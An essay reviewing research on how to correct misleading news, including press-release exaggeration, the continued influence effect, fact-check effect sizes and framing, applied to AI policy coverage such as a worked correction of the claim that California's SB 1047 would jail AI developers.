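Someone can catch a mistake about AI in the source's press release, in the reporter's draft, in the headline, or after readers have seen it. Researchers have tested corrections at most of these stages, but nearly always with health or political news. Catching a mistake early is better, because a correction after publication usually removes only part of a false belief, and the effect tends to fade.

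### Exaggeration that starts with the source

People often blame reporters for exaggeration that was already in the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, a press release would be exaggerated if it claimed that wine causes cancer when the article reported only that wine drinkers get cancer more often.

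| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the journal article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying research on animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage than accurate ones. The figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, since press officers and reporters might independently exaggerate an exciting study.

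Some of the same researchers therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices submitted 312 releases before sending them out, and the researchers chose at random how to edit each one. In some, they changed claims to match the evidence, so that "drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "may increase" if the study had found only a correlation. In others, they added a sentence on whether the study could show a cause, and some releases got both changes. The rest got a trivial edit, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could reject any edit. Two researchers who did not know which releases had changed then coded 2,257 news stories.

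Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of stories from releases randomly chosen for edits that matched their claims to the evidence, and in 52 percent of stories from the others. For the stories' opening sentences, the figures were 62 and 60 percent, too close to count as a difference. The effect was small partly because many releases were already accurate and press offices rejected 24 of the 59 edits to their main claims. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60 percent of the time after an accurate release and 32 percent after an inaccurate one. This comparison was not randomized, so it may partly reflect differences between press offices. The edits did not reduce publicity, as 55 percent of releases in both randomized groups got coverage.

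When a press release added a caveat explaining what its study could show about causes, only 20 percent of the news stories included one.

Overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the 2014 study, according to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020). The timing of the decline does not show that the study caused it.

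Cooperative university press offices are a poor model for the AI dispute. Y Combinator organized its letter to defeat SB 1047 and had no reason to let anyone soften the claim about jail. Reporters can't edit a lobbyist's letter, but they can read the bill, just as a health reporter can read the journal article. The British results suggest that if they don't, their stories will probably repeat the exaggeration.

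### Asking someone who knows

Reporters can also ask an expert to check a technical passage. Many newsrooms do not let sources read whole drafts, because a source might press for friendlier coverage, but a reporter can read two sentences about a bill to a lawyer over the phone. Services such as the Science Media Centre in London and SciLine in the United States put reporters in touch with scientists at short notice. The effect of these checks is harder to measure than the wording of press releases, because the mistakes they prevent are never published. A trial could offer the help to randomly chosen reporters and compare their stories with those of other reporters.

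The people who know most about an AI model often work for the company that made it, and a machine-learning researcher may know nothing about perjury. Official experts can also make mistakes, as the Assembly committee did when it overlooked fine-tuned models in SB 1047. Reporters will therefore learn more by asking an expert where a bill's text supports a claim than by asking whether the claim is true.

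### Headlines that contradict their stories

Reporters usually don't write their own headlines, so an accurate story can appear under a misleading headline. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested the effects of such headlines in experiments published in 2014. In one, people read an article describing a small recent rise in burglaries and a much larger fall over ten years, under a headline about either the rise or the fall. Readers better remembered the details that fit their headline. With an opinion article about genetically modified food, a headline that stressed the dangers led readers to expect more harm to health than the article justified.

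Ecker and colleagues think that a headline affects how people read the rest of a story, and that people then struggle to revise their first impression. This suggests that the Daily Caller News Foundation's headline about a super PAC that "Whiffs On Risky Bets" would have influenced even readers who reached the list of winners further down. An editor could check whether a headline would make readers forget an important sentence in the story, and rewrite the headline if so.

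### Why people keep using a claim after a correction

Readers often keep relying on a claim even after they have read a clear correction and remember it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. One explanation is that people build an account of how something happened, and a correction that only removes one part leaves a gap. They may prefer a wrong account to an incomplete one. Another explanation is that they remember the claim but forget that it was false.

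The first explanation implies that a correction should fill the gap, and an experiment in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* supports this. The researchers varied whether the correction referred to the false information directly or vaguely, and whether it offered an alternative. They then scored how much people relied on the false information, compared with people who saw no correction.

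| Correction | Fall in reliance on the false information |
|---|---|
| Direct, with an alternative | 2.53 points |
| Vague, with an alternative | 2.51 points |
| Direct, without an alternative | 1.92 points |
| Vague, without an alternative | None |

People who read a correction that only said the information was false referred to that information as often as people who read no correction. This is a problem for newspapers, whose correction notices often say only that an earlier version misstated something.

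The *Debunking Handbook* (2020), a guide by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook, Ecker and other researchers, turns such findings into advice. It recommends starting with the fact, warning readers that a myth is coming, mentioning the myth only once, explaining why it misleads, and ending with the fact again. The order may matter less than the content. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments for *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* and concluded that format makes little difference as long as the correction contains the key ingredients.

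Two other ideas for improving corrections have done poorly. A correction doesn't need to be told as a story, as the title of *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) indicates. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) found no evidence that it helps to explain whether a falsehood came from deceit or an honest mistake. Political reporters like to reveal who started a false claim. The public may have good reason to know, but this information probably won't make readers less likely to believe the claim.

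Fear of the *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, is a poor reason to avoid naming the falsehood. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reported that recent studies had failed to find the effect even under conditions that should have favoured it. A 2026 article on fact-checks during the Olympics, *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, notes that many of the earlier findings did not replicate. Naming the falsehood may even help, because corrections work best when people recognize that the claim has been corrected, according to research summarized in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*.

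### How large the effects are and how long they last

Estimates of how much corrections help on science topics vary widely, partly because researchers define success differently. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled experiments on topics such as vaccines and climate change and wrote that attempts to debunk false claims "were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

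*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) explains how Chan and Albarracín got such a low figure. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 out of 100 before they hear it, 60 afterwards, and 40 once they have read a correction. The correction lowered their belief by 20 points but left it 20 points above where it started. Chan and Albarracín counted the drop as a positive effect and the remaining 20 points as a negative one. Averaging the two gives zero, even though the correction reversed half of the increase in belief.

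Simmons got an average of 0.48 when he counted only what corrections achieved. Chan and Albarracin (2025) gave 0.39 in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, using a slightly different statistical model. They defended the combined figure because they take debunking to mean getting rid of a misconception, not just weakening it, and because only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies of corrections that failed. If so, 0.39 is probably somewhat too high. Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages, including his own, because the pooled studies are so different from one another.

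Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, who criticized Chan and Albarracin's 2023 article, estimated in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that 35 percent of the papers they checked had cited it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin checked the same 52 papers and counted only six, or 12 percent. Their article reported the positive effect of corrections separately, but its abstract did not. Even by the lower count, some academics relied on the abstract alone, as newspaper readers rely on a headline.

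Estimates for other subjects are both above and below the science figure. An earlier analysis, *Debunking* (2017) by Chan and colleagues, pooled 52 samples and found very large effects (1.14 to 1.33), although much of the false belief survived, especially in people who had thought up their own reasons for it. The effects on science topics may be smaller because people often already hold beliefs about science. For political claims, *Fact-Checking* (2020) by Walter and colleagues pooled 30 samples with 20,963 people and found an average effect of 0.29. Fact-checks were less effective when they used a "truth scale", refuted only part of a claim, or dealt with campaign statements. Many fact-checks of super PAC ads about AI bills would do all three.

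Corrections also wear off. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect disappeared within two weeks. Short reminders of the correction made it last significantly longer. An experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also found that a correction made much less difference after a delay. The false claim's influence had shrunk by then too, so some of the change was ordinary forgetting. Fading may not be inevitable. A 2026 manuscript, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, claims a lasting change on a subject where earlier attempts to change beliefs with facts had failed.

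A newspaper can easily remind readers of a correction by adding a clause with the correct information to every later story on the subject. It can also use *prebunking*, which *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) describes as giving people the correction before they see the false claim. For example, a local paper that expects a wave of ads about an AI bill could explain the bill the week before they start.

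### Correct beliefs and unchanged opinions

A reader can accept that a claim was false and still keep the opinion it supported. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs but does not change views about the War* reports that correcting pro-Kremlin falsehoods about the invasion of Ukraine, including for people in Russia, reduced false beliefs but did not change views of the war. It also notes that a single fact-check generally has little or no effect on attitudes, while several at once sometimes shift them.

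People with no settled opinion may react differently. *Fact-checking election-campaign misinformation* studied 406 people in a simulated election in an unfamiliar country, with invented candidates. Fact-checked candidates became much less popular and lost many votes. Most voters in 2026 had opinions about Trump, but probably few had one about the FRONTIER Act or its sponsors, so a correction about the bill might change more minds than one about Trump.

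Fact-checks can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* describes tests of fact-checking, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures also lowered belief in accurate statements. Fact-checkers who call one claim about an AI bill false should therefore also say which related claims are true.

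### Changing a frame

All of these experiments dealt with false statements, but a frame usually contains none. If a story about Alex Bores covers only the money spent against him, every figure may be accurate, and the remedy is to add what his law does. There is limited evidence on whether this works for AI. Bingaman and colleagues tested a hopeful and a frightening sentence together, and the results were inconclusive.

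The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, has tried to change how Americans think about AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, adding that it is not conscious, and explaining who chooses the data and who uses the results. It also recommends writing that AI "echoes" society's biases.

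FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes three online surveys that randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read a short text or nothing and then asked what they believed about AI. Texts that described human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 to 6 percent compared with people who read nothing. A text that compared AI to an amplifier lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4 percent. An "echo" text raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent when it mentioned powerful people, but by only 1.75 percent when it did not.

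These texts corrected some mistaken claims about AI, such as the idea that its results are always accurate, but none corrected a news report. The surveys measured beliefs right after reading, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. The third survey divided 3,379 people among 14 texts and a group that read nothing, with about 225 people in each group. The supplement doesn't describe any adjustment for making so many comparisons, so some of the effects may be due to chance. According to the supplement, the surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, long before the AI agents of 2026.

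The advice also takes a side. The institute treats the fear that AI threatens human existence as a misconception and counts it as progress when focus groups stop talking about that threat, which someone who holds the safety position would call a loss. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit based on the research, rejects both optimism and dystopia as unproductive storylines and closes with a note about how "progressive movements" should talk about AI. The advice is for people who hold something close to the present-harms position, and a newspaper that adopted all of it would be promoting that position.

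Some of the institute's advice is still useful to reporters, especially the advice to explain how something works instead of just asserting that it does harm. The institute also admits that its own wording, which tells people that AI isn't like a human, may make AI sound objective and free of error. This fits the German finding about machine-like wording.

### Correcting the claim about jail

Suppose that in June 2024 a newspaper had printed this sentence, which is invented but repeats the claim in Y Combinator's letter:

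> SB 1047 would send AI developers to jail if they fail to foresee how someone might misuse their software.

This is an advocate's claim reported as a provision of a bill. A typical correction might read:

> An earlier version of this article misstated the penalties in SB 1047. We have updated it.

The notice is accurate and nearly useless. It does not mention jail, so readers may not realize which sentence was wrong, and it does not explain what the penalties were. It is vague and offers no alternative, the combination that did nothing in the experiment. Adding that Wiener called the claim "categorically false" would hardly help, because readers would then see two sides in a dispute that the text of the bill can settle. A stronger version could read:

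> Correction: SB 1047 would punish AI developers who knowingly lie to the state about complying with the bill. It would not jail developers who fail to foresee how someone might misuse their software, contrary to what this article said on Monday. Developers would have to certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury, which requires knowingly stating something false. The claim about jail came from a letter that the startup accelerator Y Combinator organized.

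The first sentence gives readers the correct penalty to remember in place of the false one. The second states the mistake once, so readers who saw the original will recognize it. The third explains why the claim seemed plausible and why it was wrong.

That explanation may weaken the correction, because it confirms that the bill included a criminal penalty, and fact-checks that refute only part of a claim tend to have less effect. Leaving out the perjury clause would make the correction simpler but as misleading as Wiener's statement that the bill would not send anyone to prison. The last sentence, about Y Combinator, identifies who was spreading the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers's results suggest that it won't make the correction more convincing, so an editor who needs space should cut it first.

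The newspaper would also have to fix the headline if it mentioned jail. Its next story on the bill could include a reminder, such as "the bill, which would punish developers for knowingly lying to the state but not for honest mistakes". Readers who already opposed SB 1047 would probably still oppose it, and some would have good reasons. a16z's objection that executives would have to swear to guesses doesn't depend on the false claim. The newspaper would have had to rewrite the reminder within weeks, because lawmakers had replaced the perjury clause with civil liability by the end of August.
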